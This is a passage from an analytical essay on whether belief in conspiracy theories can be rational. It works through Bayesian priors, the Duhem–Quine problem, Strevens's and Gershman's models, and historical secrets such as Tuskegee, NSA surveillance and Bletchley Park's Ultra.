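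| What the theory needs | Events like that | Prior | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the theory is true, to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy of any kind | 1,000 | 10% | 9 |
| More than 100 people in on it | 50 | 0.5% | 199 |
| More than 1,000 people, silent for ten years | 2 | 0.02% | 4,999 |

A believer who defends a theory of the largest kind by pointing out that conspiracies are common is using the first row's prior of 10%, but the right prior is 0.02%. These priors are for some plot of the right size, so a theory that also names the plotters should start lower. The last row already allows for ten years of silence, so a critic who starts from it can't count that silence against the theory again.

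The records are incomplete, since historians can't list plots that nobody exposed. But even if nine out of ten plots of the largest kind were missing, the true number would be 20 instead of two and the prior would be 0.2%, still far below 10%.

Comparing a theory with a narrower class of cases can also raise its prior. James McCord, one of the men police arrested at the Watergate, was the security coordinator of Nixon's re-election committee. Most burglaries have nothing to do with presidents, but far more than one in ten burglaries by a campaign's security coordinator must involve somebody senior in the campaign. The theory that the campaign was behind the break-in therefore deserved a high prior from the first week.

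Critics sometimes defend a low prior with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis is usually best. A conspiracy needs people to meet, agree and keep quiet, so it seems more complicated than rival explanations. *Popper Revisited* gives a counterexample from COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme for disrupting groups it considered subversive. The FBI sometimes forged anonymous letters accusing civil rights workers of affairs, in order to break up their marriages. To a husband who receives one, the simple explanation is that a malicious acquaintance wrote it, and the idea that the FBI did sounds absurd.

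Until the programme became public in 1971, such a husband had no way of knowing that the FBI did this sort of thing, so it was reasonable for him to think a forgery very unlikely, even though he was wrong. A husband who received a similar letter in 1975 should have taken the possibility much more seriously. This supports Basham and Dentith's claim that known conspiracies should affect the prior probability of later theories. But the FBI's record is evidence about the FBI and similar agencies, and barely raises the probability of a theory about vaccine researchers.

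A theory can also be right that people conspired to bring about an event but wrong that they caused it, as Dentith (2012) warns in *In defence of conspiracy theories*. A group might be plotting to kill a politician who then dies in an ordinary car crash. Evidence of the plot should raise suspicion about the crash, but investigators would still need evidence that somebody had tampered with the car.

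### Deferring to experts

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks most people shouldn't try to settle such questions for themselves. In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007), he argues that it is "almost never rational" to accept a conspiracy theory that contradicts the relevant epistemic authorities. By this he means the wide network of people who gather and test claims, such as engineers, academics and journalists, not just government spokesmen. Many kinds of knowledge are available only to members of such a network, because members depend on one another's methods, data and criticism. Someone who embraces a conspiracy theory risks losing touch with this network, and so losing the means to find out whether the theory is true.

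Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, adds that laypeople who research expert topics are likely to end up knowing less than if they had accepted expert testimony. He thinks it is no accident that conspiracy theorists recommend such research. He still sees some value in it, since it can improve people's understanding of a subject, and suggests doing it to explore the subject, not to overrule the experts.

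Dentith (2018), in *Expertise and conspiracy theories*, replies that Levy confuses being an expert with being in a position of authority. Expertise and authority diverged sharply in the Soviet Union, where the state backed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity and biologists who disagreed lost their posts, and some their lives. Someone who deferred to the official view of heredity, or to the court in the Moscow trial, would have been wrong.

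Levy can fairly answer that neither case involved a working network of experts, because the state punished dissent. But a layperson then needs evidence about the particular case to judge whether a network is working before deferring to it. Structural engineers in many countries could examine how the World Trade Center fell, and they had little to fear from disagreeing with the US government. In the autumn of 1972, no comparable group had examined whether the White House was covering up its part in Watergate, and the main people denying it were the suspects. Levy's argument is therefore a strong reason to reject the controlled-demolition theory, but it was hardly any reason to reject the Watergate theory in 1972.

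Simpson and Handfield (2025) dispute a stronger claim from Levy's book *Bad Beliefs*, that it is rational to defer to apparent authorities without question because of their expert status. Simpson and Handfield share Levy's wider aim of improving the information around people instead of relying on each person to think critically. People can question experts and still defer to them a great deal. For example, a patient who knows nothing about oncology can ask for a second opinion and then do what both doctors advise.

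In November 2025, Thorpe and Kallestrup defined a conspiracy theory as one undermined by the testimony of epistemic superiors, people better placed to know. Generalism follows from this definition, because anyone who believes such a theory does so against better-informed testimony. But we can't tell whether a theory about a plot meets the definition until we have found out who is better placed to know, what they say, and whether the plotters have influenced them. Particularists want to examine all of these things anyway.

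### Gullible believers

Quassim Cassam started with the believers rather than the theories. In his essay *Bad Thinkers* (2015), he imagined a man called Oliver, who spends his spare time on websites about 9/11 and is sure it was an inside job. Oliver can give reasons, but Cassam thinks they don't explain his belief, since other people see the same material and aren't convinced. Cassam thinks a better explanation is that Oliver has intellectual vices, habits of mind such as gullibility and carelessness that get in the way of knowledge.

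Cassam may be right about Oliver, but that can't show the theory is false, because careless people sometimes believe true things. In Bayesian terms, if Oliver would believe in an inside job whether or not there was one, the likelihood ratio of his belief is 1, so we should ignore his belief rather than count it against the theory. If careful people had once taken the theory seriously, investigated it and given it up, leaving only people like Oliver, that would be evidence against it, but only because of the careful people's investigation.

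We also need to know that a theory is bad before blaming someone's character for believing it. An editor in 1972 might have thought Woodward and Bernstein obsessive for chasing a burglary story week after week. According to Hagen, Cassam instead argued in a 2019 book that conspiracy theories function as political propaganda, often in support of racist or right-wing causes. That may be a good reason to worry about their effects, but propagandists can also use true claims.

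### How much suspicion particularists accept

Particularists are less tolerant of conspiracy theories than their critics suggest. Dentith's *Suspicious conspiracy theories* lists several features that justify suspicion. A theory may have circulated for years without gaining any evidence, or involve a plot that its members had every reason to betray. It may make fantastical claims, such as that lizard people rule the world. It may also repeat a story that has failed before. After every mass shooting in the United States, for example, someone claims that the government staged it to justify gun control.

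One such feature justifies only a weak suspicion, which is enough reason to put off investigating a theory but not to call it false. Dentith imagines that climate scientists, desperate at governments' inaction, decide tomorrow to exaggerate their results in secret. People would compare any theory that this was happening to the old accusations of climate fraud, and this time they would be wrong to dismiss it. However, two or more of the features together can justify a strong suspicion that a theory is unwarranted.

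This is close to what more cautious generalists say. According to *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, they think there is something wrong "prima facie" or "by default" with believing a conspiracy theory, because of features that all such theories share. Stokes (2018), in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, agrees that strict generalism has failed but thinks that pure particularism ignores history. He argues that people who propose conspiracy theories take part in a social practice with its own stock explanations, and that the record of this practice gives us some reason to reject the next claim of the same kind. Stokes also raises a moral concern, that false accusations of conspiracy harm innocent people.

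In a conference talk in July 2026, Dentith and Pigden argued that such cautious versions of generalism don't achieve what their supporters want. Among others, they criticised Keith Harris, who recommends being sceptical of conspiracy theories that contradict the authorities before looking at the evidence for any particular one. They say that if this scepticism is weak enough to be reasonable, it is too weak to justify dismissing the theories.

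That depends on what dismissing a theory involves. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 tips about conspiracies, and five are true. A full investigation takes a reporter a week, so investigating every tip would take one reporter about 19 years. But an hour's checking of each tip can pick out four of the five true ones while letting through only 5% of the false ones, or about 50. Investigating the remaining 54 takes about a year, and each has about a 7% chance of being true, up from 0.5%.

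A reader who hears one of the original tips and has no time to check it can reasonably disbelieve it, since it is 99.5% likely to be false. But the newspaper would be wrong to throw all the tips away because each is probably false. So a general suspicion can be reasonable and justify much disbelief, contrary to what Dentith and Pigden argue, but it can't justify a rule that nobody should investigate. In the summer of 1972, most Americans had no particular reason to believe Nixon was hiding something, but the *Washington Post* had good reason to keep two reporters on the story.

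## The case that protecting a conspiracy belief can be rational

When evidence goes against a conspiracy theory, believers often keep the theory and stop trusting whoever supplied the evidence. Poth and Dolega argue that this response, which critics see as a refusal to learn, can follow correctly from what the believer already thought. They rely on a formula by the philosopher Michael Strevens, which Gershman had earlier used to explain why many kinds of belief survive contrary evidence.

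### The Duhem–Quine problem

One of Poth and Dolega's examples is the theory that Princess Diana, who died after a car crash in Paris in 1997, is still alive. Pictures of her funeral refute the theory only if the press reports such events reliably. If she were alive and the press were reliable, there would be no such pictures, so three possibilities remain: she is alive and the press is unreliable, she is dead and the press is reliable, or she is dead and the press is unreliable.

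Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Duhem raised it only for physics, but in 1951 W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs, including everyday ones about history and geography. He compared them to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation doesn't fit, we can revise our beliefs in many different places, and we don't have to give up any particular one.

Logic alone would let anyone keep any belief by changing enough of the others. But the three remaining possibilities are usually not equally probable, and Strevens used their probabilities to work out how much to blame each claim.

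### Strevens's formula

Call the core claim h and the auxiliary hypothesis a. Strevens assumes that the evidence affects h only by ruling out the combination of h and a. The new probability of h is then its probability given that h and a are not both true. If they are not both true but h is, then a must be false, so

new P(h) = P(h and not-a) / P(not both h and a)

By the chain rule, the numerator is P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)), and the probability that both claims are true is P(h) × P(a | h). This gives

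new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a | h))

(In deriving the same formula, Poth and Dolega write that the probabilities of "h and a" and "h and not-a" must add up to 1. They add up to P(h), but the slip doesn't affect the result.)

Suppose a believer thinks it 90% probable that Diana is alive, and a doubter thinks it 5% probable. Before the funeral, both give the press a 50% chance of being reliable, whether or not she is alive. The pictures then rule out the first row of this table, and the other rows grow in proportion to fill the gap:

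| | Believer before | Believer after | Doubter before | Doubter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, press reliable | 45% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Alive, press unreliable | 45% | 81.8% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Dead, press reliable | 5% | 9.1% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| Dead, press unreliable | 5% | 9.1% | 47.5% | 48.7% |

The believer is now 82% confident that Diana is alive and only 9% confident in the press. The doubter's confidence that she is alive falls to 2.6%, while trust in the press barely changes, at 49%. They used to agree about the press, but after seeing the same pictures and following the same rule, they now disagree sharply.

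It looks as if the believer has resisted the evidence, but the odds tell a different story. In odds, Strevens's formula becomes

new odds on h = old odds on h × (1 − P(a | h))

The evidence halves both people's odds, taking the believer's from 9:1 to 4.5:1 and the doubter's from 1:19 to 1:38. A strong prior therefore doesn't weaken the evidence, and the believer ends up confident only because they started out so confident.

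Strevens himself noted that the formula fails if the evidence bears on the core claim in some other way. In a 2005 reply, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued that assuming it doesn't is a much stronger assumption than it looks and oversimplifies the Duhem–Quine problem. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* also favors an earlier method by Jon Dorling, which estimates how probable the evidence is under each combination of core claim and auxiliary. Strevens's assumption is reasonable in the Diana case, because anyone faking a death would need a funeral, but it is less reasonable for many other excuses.

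### Gershman on excuses that fit the evidence perfectly

Gershman argues that people can hold on to a belief by purely rational means if they begin with a strong belief in the core claim and favour auxiliary hypotheses that make the awkward evidence very probable. Psychologists usually attribute such persistence to wishful thinking or some other bias. Gershman doesn't deny that these biases exist, but points out that a person without them could behave in the same way.

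Some experiments suggest that people discount evidence sensibly when they think somebody may have tampered with it. In one by Gershman and colleagues, players chose between two gold mines, each with its own fixed chance of yielding gold instead of rocks. In one condition, players knew that a bandit sometimes swapped the contents for rocks. In another, they knew that a tycoon sometimes swapped them for gold, but in neither condition did they know when a swap had happened. They learned more from finding rocks when there was a tycoon than when there was a bandit, as they should, since a tycoon would never have put the rocks there. But these players knew for certain that the bandit existed, whereas conspiracy theorists have to infer that somebody is tampering.

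The same reasoning may explain the result of a well-known 1979 experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies. One found that the penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced of its original view. Strevens's formula can't produce this result, because it never raises the probability of the core claim. Gershman cites a richer model by Jern and colleagues, in which readers suspect researchers of distorting their findings. An unwelcome study can then strengthen that suspicion, and with it the reader's original belief.

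Gershman's account requires excuses to fit the evidence perfectly, meaning that the evidence is certain if the core claim is true and the auxiliary hypothesis is false. This rarely holds for an excuse chosen in advance. Suppose someone is 90% sure that officials rigged an election, and thinks there is an even chance that the officials in charge of a recount are honest. Honest officials would expose the fraud. Corrupt ones might refuse or delay the recount, destroy the ballots or fake the result, and the believer has no idea which. The recount then goes ahead and confirms the original result.

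If the election was fair, we can treat this outcome as certain. If it was rigged, the outcome's probability is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, because only one of the four dishonest responses produces it. The believer's confidence should therefore fall from 90% to 53%. Strevens's formula would give 82%, because it treats a confirmed result as certain if the officials are corrupt.

Gershman tries to justify that certainty by assuming that people expect only a few auxiliaries to be plausible. But the believer could be sure that the officials had settled on one response and still not know which one, so each would have a probability of 0.25 before the recount. The appendix to Gershman's article calculates the auxiliaries' probabilities after the evidence has ruled out those that don't fit it, then uses these probabilities to calculate how probable the evidence was. This counts the same evidence twice,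 as a believer does when calling an inquiry corrupt only because it found nothing.

The psychological evidence for this part of the account is also mixed. Gershman cites an experiment in which people made up rules that picked out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. 83% of the rules covered no more than a fifth of the numbers. This shows that people propose narrow hypotheses, but not that they consider only a few plausible. There is better evidence that people prefer explanations that leave nothing to chance. When four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time, they inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

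Gershman thinks defending a conspiracy theory requires a growing number of auxiliary hypotheses. Holocaust deniers, for instance, have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, immigration statistics contradict them. If they then say the statistics are false, they have to explain why someone falsified them. On Gershman's account, believing all this would be rational only if the theory predicted the evidence well enough to make up for its extra complexity.

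### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens calls some rescues of a core claim "glorious" and others "desperate". His example of a glorious one is the discovery of Neptune. Suppose an astronomer in 1845 was 99% sure of Newton's law and 80% sure that there were no undiscovered planets. If the orbit of Uranus showed only that the two could not both be true, the astronomer's confidence in the law should have fallen to 95% and confidence that there were no undiscovered planets to 4%. Newton's law had a long record of success, so astronomers were right to blame the assumption about planets.

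Poth and Dolega apply the distinction to conspiracy theories. They count the Watergate theory as a glorious rescue, like Neptune. Their example of a desperate rescue is the false theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A believer who sees a photograph of Gates receiving a vaccine can answer that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water. Poth and Dolega call this answer desperate if the believer had good reason to trust health workers and little evidence for the theory.

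They are right about the theory, but the photograph is a poor test of it. The result depends on P(a | h), the probability that the photograph is genuine if there is a plot. If a believer who began at 90% thought the photograph 95% likely to be genuine even if Gates was guilty, the formula would cut that confidence to 31%. But a believer may trust nurses in general and still think that a man capable of planning a pandemic would fake a photograph. If P(a | h) is only 5%, confidence falls from 90% to 89.5%. That small change is reasonable, since a real plotter could easily stage such a picture, but starting at 90% was a mistake.

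Poth and Dolega accept that a conspiracy belief can be irrational, but they attribute this to believers' failure to settle, over time, on a stable set of beliefs that the evidence supports, not to the way believers update. They argue that a core claim loses some probability each time believers save it with an excuse, so a theory that keeps needing excuses must eventually fail. They put the flat Earth and QAnon theories in this class, and leave open whether the theory that the CIA was involved in the American crack epidemic belongs there.

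As with the inquiries that found no plot, how fast a theory falls depends on whether each failure needs a new excuse. Suppose the believer in Diana's survival faces a series of problems: the pictures, then the doctors' statements, then the family's, and so on. If each source independently has an even chance of being reliable given that she is alive, each one halves the odds. If one excuse disposes of them all, only the first costs anything:

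| Pieces of contrary evidence | A separate excuse for each | One excuse for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 69% | 82% |
| 3 | 53% | 82% |
| 5 | 22% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 82% |

So the core claim doesn't always lose probability each time contrary evidence appears. Once the believer has concluded that every possible source is lying, further statements from those sources have no effect. But such a sweeping excuse should have a much lower starting probability. If there were only a 1% chance that every source would lie if Diana were alive, the first piece of evidence would cut the believer's confidence that she is alive from 90% to 8%.

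People seem to respond to this difference in other settings. Gershman describes a study by Weber and Crocker in which people revised a stereotype more when the traits that didn't fit it were spread over many members of the group than when a few members had most of them. Setting aside many ordinary exceptions takes an excuse for each, while one excuse is enough for a few odd individuals.

Another weakness of the long-run test is that failure to settle is a sign that something has gone wrong but doesn't show what. Someone who updates correctly, and each time needs a separate excuse with an even chance of being true, can't still be 90% confident after ten failures. Anyone who stays that confident has either updated wrongly, which Poth and Dolega say is not the problem, or assigned the excuses unusual probabilities before any of the evidence came in. The test is also slow. Poth and Dolega concede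 that many glorious rescues in science may have looked desperate at the time, and a newspaper reader in the autumn of 1972 had to judge before the Watergate tapes came out.

Gershman concludes from the formula that attacking a core belief directly should achieve relatively little, so it is better to work on the auxiliaries first. If the believer in Diana's survival came to think the press 95% reliable before seeing the funeral pictures, the pictures would lower their confidence to 31% instead of 82%. However, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that counterarguments from an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so direct argument can still help.

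### Where the starting probabilities come from

A person can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still believe nonsense, because the rule only determines how to get from old probabilities to new ones. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* suggests that people who kept believing the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, even after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another, were reasoning rationally from strongly skewed priors.

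A skewed prior is not enough to explain this. If someone was 99% sure that the election was rigged, and ten court rulings each halved the odds, their confidence would fall to 9%. To be 90% sure afterward, they would have had to start at about 99.99%. Some of the suits failed on procedural grounds, so those rulings were weaker evidence than this, and a believer might also think that the fraud was too well hidden for any court to find. But then the explanation depends on the believer's assumptions about the courts and the fraud as well as on the prior, and those assumptions need support too.

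Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, raises a similar worry about Poth and Dolega's approach. A belief that is bizarre given my background beliefs may be reasonable given yours, but we can then ask what made yours reasonable, which threatens to start a regress. A believer may have a good answer, such as a government's record of lying. But the formula would apply equally to someone who distrusts a source only because it contradicts the theory, which is the mistake Napolitano criticised.

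The formula also doesn't show how to find out which claim is false. Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that Bayesian reconstructions don't solve the problem of which hypothesis should be blamed, though working scientists often do. One way is to test an auxiliary hypothesis separately. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on atoms under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which would have meant that the atoms were giving off particles, but Rutherford's assistants saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could have reached it, and they reported flashes at the same rate.

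Chadwick's test did not depend on how much anyone trusted the assistants beforehand. It would have worked equally well on a physicist who was 90% sure of Pettersson's result and one who was 5% sure. People who dismiss a source as unreliable when it contradicts a conspiracy theory could test the source in a similar way, by checking what it says about matters where they already know the truth. If the source is accurate on those, they have to find another excuse or become less confident in the theory.

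### Beliefs that seem too costly to reject

Unlike the accounts so far, the model in *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind* (Rigoli, 2022) includes what a person wants or fears. In this model, people weigh their prior beliefs, the new evidence, and the consequences they expect from accepting or rejecting each hypothesis. They then accept the hypothesis with the better expected consequences, without noticing that anything besides the evidence has influenced them.

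Rigoli's example is the false theory that oligarchs developed COVID-19 vaccines to make people infertile. If the theory has probability p, accepting it has the lower expected cost when

p × (cost of wrongly rejecting it) > (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly accepting it)

A young woman who badly wants children and is unlikely to fall seriously ill with COVID-19 might rate the harm of wrongly rejecting the theory at 100, on an arbitrary scale, and the harm of wrongly avoiding the vaccine at 5. She would accept the theory at any probability above about 5%. A grandmother for whom these harms are 1 and 100 would accept it only above 99%. The two women could therefore reach different decisions even if they had read the same articles and agreed on how probable the theory was.

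The model predicts that the young woman will be biased towards the frightening hypothesis because it would be the worse one to reject by mistake. This differs from wishful thinking, since she would much prefer the vaccine to be safe. Other psychologists have proposed that evolution gave everyone a general tendency to suspect plots, because missing a real one could be fatal. Rigoli thinks people weigh the consequences of being wrong afresh in each case, so the bias can also work against conspiracy theories, as it does for the grandmother.

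Rigoli also predicts that people will accept conspiracy theories they stand to gain from, though nobody had tested this at the time. Rigoli suggests the example of Philip IV of France, who accused the Knights Templar of conspiring against Christianity and then confiscated their property. This is weak evidence for a theory of belief, because Philip could have made the accusation without believing it.

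The model may explain why some people accept a conspiracy theory, but it doesn't make the belief reasonable. A homeowner who buys fire insurance guards against a small risk without believing that the house will burn down. Similarly, a woman who thought there was a 5% chance that a vaccine caused infertility might have reason to avoid it, but no reason to believe the claim. In this case even avoiding the vaccine is a mistake, because researchers have looked for such an effect and found none, which puts the probability far below 5%.

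To an observer, a person guided by fear can look just like one with a strong prior. One way to tell them apart would be to change what is at stake but keep the evidence the same. Strevens's formula doesn't include the stakes, so someone who follows it should be no less sure that a vaccine causes infertility after deciding not to have children. In Rigoli's model, that decision could be enough to change their mind.

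### How people explain a surprising fact

Gershman wrote that nobody had yet tested the Bayesian account systematically. Researchers would first have to measure which hypotheses a person is considering, how probable the person finds each one, and how strongly each predicts the evidence. Bayes' rule would then determine exactly how probable the person should find each hypothesis after seeing the evidence. In simpler experiments, people's judgements usually reflected both priors and likelihoods but didn't follow the rule exactly.

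In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) studied an earlier step, the excuses people come up with. They repeated and extended an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a sketch of a student called Tom W., based on psychological tests "of uncertain validity". The sketch described him as clever, orderly and unsympathetic to other people. Participants guessed what he went on to study, then learned that he was training to teach disabled children and had to explain how this fitted the sketch.

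Only 8% of the 119 participants questioned the sketch, though its source was plainly doubtful. Three quarters made up something new, for example that Tom had had a hard childhood and wanted to help others. The researchers added a story about social relations and one about physical events:

| Story | Doubted the first report | Added an auxiliary hypothesis | Could not reconcile the two |
|---|---|---|---|
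| Tom W.'s personality | 8% | 75% | 7% |
| Social relations | 42% | 47% | 12% |
| Physical events | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Across the three stories, 37% of answers doubted the original report and 52% added an auxiliary. (The paper's discussion says that fewer than 20% doubted it in all domains, but its own results show this only for Tom W.)

These answers come easily, but they may still be reasonable. The sketch doesn't rule out Tom's choice of career, and some unsympathetic people do become teachers. Participants also had reason to tell a story, because their task was to give a theory that explained the relationship between the report and the outcome.

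In a second experiment, 29 people read pairs of conflicting reports from sources of varying credibility. In one pair, an anonymous blog post accused a politician of corruption, and a respected news outlet then refuted it in detail. Participants could have dismissed the less credible source, but they added an auxiliary hypothesis in 27% of cases. When a weak report came first and a strong one followed, 38% did so, slightly more than the 35% who rejected the weak report. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no clear effect of credibility, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

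The two experiments show that people readily invent auxiliary hypotheses even when they have nothing to protect, since neither involved a conspiracy theory or any other belief that participants already held. The experiments couldn't show whether people give those hypotheses the right probability, because nobody asked participants how likely they had thought a hard childhood was before they needed it to explain Tom's career.

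## How long real secrets have lasted

A believer who says a plot has stayed hidden for decades is also making a claim about how well people keep secrets, and the history of real secrets can help test it. Grimes took his leak rates from three secrets that came out: the Tuskegee syphilis study, the NSA's PRISM programme and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. In each case, somebody had complained or talked years before the public took much notice.

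### The Tuskegee study

The US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study in 1932 to record the effects of untreated syphilis. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study enrolled 600 Black men, of whom 399 had syphilis. The researchers said they were treating the men for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and offered free meals, medical examinations and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the preferred treatment for syphilis and becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it.

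Many people knew about the Tuskegee study. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) lists the state and county health authorities, the Tuskegee Institute and two hospitals among those who helped, while a New York charity paid for autopsies and burials. The researchers also published their results, and Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* counts 13 reports in medical journals between 1936 and 1973. Doctors with access to a good library could have learned about the study, although the men in it did not know what was happening to them.

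A few people objected to the study. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* mentions doctors at two other universities who protested after learning about it from lectures or articles. Bill Jenkins, who worked for the Public Health Service, belonged to a group of Black professionals who sent an editorial condemning it to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Hagen quotes the historian Susan Reverby as saying that nothing came of the editorial.

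Peter Buxtun succeeded where they had failed, but it took him almost six years. He traced people with venereal disease in San Francisco for the Public Health Service. In the mid-1960s he overheard a colleague describing a syphilis patient in Alabama. A doctor had given the man penicillin, which upset officials who were using him as a research subject. Buxtun phoned the agency in charge, asked for everything it had on the study, and received about ten reports.

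In November 1966 he wrote to William Brown, the head of the service's venereal disease section. Brown and his colleagues summoned him to Atlanta the following March and told him off. After a second letter, Brown convened a panel of outside experts, who decided against stopping the study.

Buxtun left for law school and began telling journalists about the study. One of them wasn't interested. In 1972 another, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press, asked whether he had any documents, and he drove her to his flat to see them. Stobbe (2024), in *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86*, reports that she passed them to an investigative reporter, Jean Heller. Heller's story, reprinted in the Associated Press's *50th anniversary* (2022), appeared on 25 July, and the study ended about four months later. Hagen points out that officials could not deny findings their own researchers had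 published.

Grimes's leak rate for the study depends far more on how many people could have revealed the secret than on how many years are counted. Counting all 40 years instead of 25 lowers the rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million people per year. If only 100 people, rather than 6,700, could have revealed the secret, the rate would be about 175 per million. If we include 20,000 doctors who might have read one of the reports, it would be 0.9 per million.

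Hagen argues that the Tuskegee study counts against Grimes's argument even with the figure of 6,700, because if that many people kept a secret for 40 years, nobody can safely dismiss a theory about a plot of similar size and age. But doctors could read about the study in journals, so it is a poor precedent for a plot whose existence has to stay hidden. Hagen acknowledges that most alleged conspiracies don't resemble Tuskegee in this respect.

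### Warnings before the NSA and FBI exposures

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how extensively the agency was spying on internet users. Others had already made similar claims. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported this and Congress got involved, but Hagen says little happened as a result. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed part of what the agency was doing. Drake went to Congress first and to a newspaper reporter only when that failed, and the government prosecuted him.

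Klein revealed part of a broader secret, that the NSA was collecting communications in bulk with the help of private companies. He cannot have leaked PRISM, because Grimes counts its six years from 2007. How long the secret lasted therefore depends on which secret we mean. Hagen thinks officials could silence Drake and Binney or dismiss them as cranks, whereas Snowden brought proof. Getting that proof took meticulous planning and great personal risk, so the same secret might easily have lasted much longer.

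Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about unsound methods in its laboratory, but they ignored him. He then took the matter to the Department of Justice and lost his job. Grimes dates the exposure to 1998. A later review by the FBI and the Department of Justice found that at least 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Some analysts may have believed what they told the courts. If so, they had no secret to reveal, and counting them as people who kept quiet makes secrets look easier to keep than they are.

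### Bletchley Park

Britain's wartime codebreakers kept a bigger secret. They worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, reading German military messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. The staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*, and to about 9,000 a year later. The public learned about their work, codenamed Ultra, only in 1974.

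Officials had not expected Ultra to stay secret for so long. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) describes how intelligence chiefs insisted in July 1945 that nobody should ever disclose it, though keeping it secret for even a few years seemed almost impossible. They expected historians who compared British and German records to notice that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to have relied on spies. So officials told the government's own historians about Ultra and ordered them to leave it out of their books. They also required tens of thousands of intelligence staff to stay silent and checked the memoirs of ministers and generals. A book on naval intelligence published in 1968 still had asterisks in place of its references to Ultra.

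The secret leaked even during the war, when John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley, passed material to Moscow. A Polish book told the story of Enigma in 1967, and Gustave Bertrand published a French account in 1973, but hardly anyone in Britain or America noticed. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, attributes this partly to readers' indifference to foreign-language books. Earlier claims about codebreaking had also tended to appear alongside sensational stories of doubtful origin, so people discounted them all.

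In 1974 Frederick Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* in English. Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, says that this broke an oath of lifelong secrecy that Winterbotham himself had administered to wartime recruits. *Ultra revelations* adds that the government had somewhat relaxed its ban on mentioning Ultra that spring. According to Aldrich, officials had been planning to release some of the codebreaking records themselves. But that December a minister told Parliament that the Official Secrets Act still applied to people who had worked in wartime intelligence (Hansard, 1974).

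If 9,000 people shared the secret from 1945 to 1974, its chance of lasting that long under the leak model is 35% at Grimes's lowest leak rate. At his highest rate, the chance is far below one in a billion, so that rate can't apply to every kind of secret.

The codebreakers had little reason to talk, however. They were proud of their work, had sworn an oath and could go to prison for breaking it. At Tuskegee, too, most of the staff who knew about the study saw nothing wrong with it. We can learn little from either case about a secret that would horrify most of the people keeping it. For example, a plot to hide the harm done by a vaccine would need the silence of doctors who vaccinate their own children.

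Bletchley does support the particularists on another point, that deferring to experts can lead to the wrong answer. Someone who suspected in 1960 that the Allies had read Germany's most secret messages would have found no support in the official histories, because the government had told its historians to hide the truth.

### From leak to accepted exposure

The leak model assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret. In these four cases, years passed between an early warning or leak and the point at which the public accepted it:

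| Secret | Early warning or leak | Accepted exposure | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study | Buxtun's letter, 1966 | 1972 | 6 |
| NSA surveillance | Klein's allegation, 2006 | 2013 | 7 |
| FBI laboratory | Whitehurst's letters, from 1992 | 1998 | 6 |
| Ultra | Polish book, 1967 | 1974 | 7 |

Buxtun and Whitehurst first complained inside their own organisations, so not all of these are leaks to the public. Four cases are also too few to draw conclusions from the similar delays, especially since all four secrets came out.

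The assumption about leaks distorts the model's arithmetic less than Hagen suggests, though he considers it one of the model's main faults. Grimes worked backwards from exposures that the public had accepted, so his leak rate already includes the chance of acceptance. For example, if each person talks at a rate of 20 per million per year and the public accepts one disclosure in five, the rate of accepted exposures is 4 per million per person per year. But the chance of acceptance may be much lower for other plots, particularly if nobody can get hold of documents.

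Hagen's point is a stronger objection to the everyday version of the argument, that "someone would have talked", because in some famous cases people have. E. Howard Hunt, a CIA officer and Watergate conspirator, said on his deathbed that he had been on the fringes of a plot to kill Kennedy. Loyd Jowers confessed to a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies, and a jury in a civil case brought by King's family believed him. Hagen claims only that confessions do not settle the matter, not that these ones are true.

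Confessions shouldn't settle whether the CIA killed Kennedy, because famous crimes attract false ones. Suppose there is a 60% chance of at least one confession if the CIA killed him, and a 40% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Snowden's documents were much stronger evidence, since a crank could hardly have produced them. Hagen notes that even Watergate might have stayed in doubt without the Oval Office tapes.

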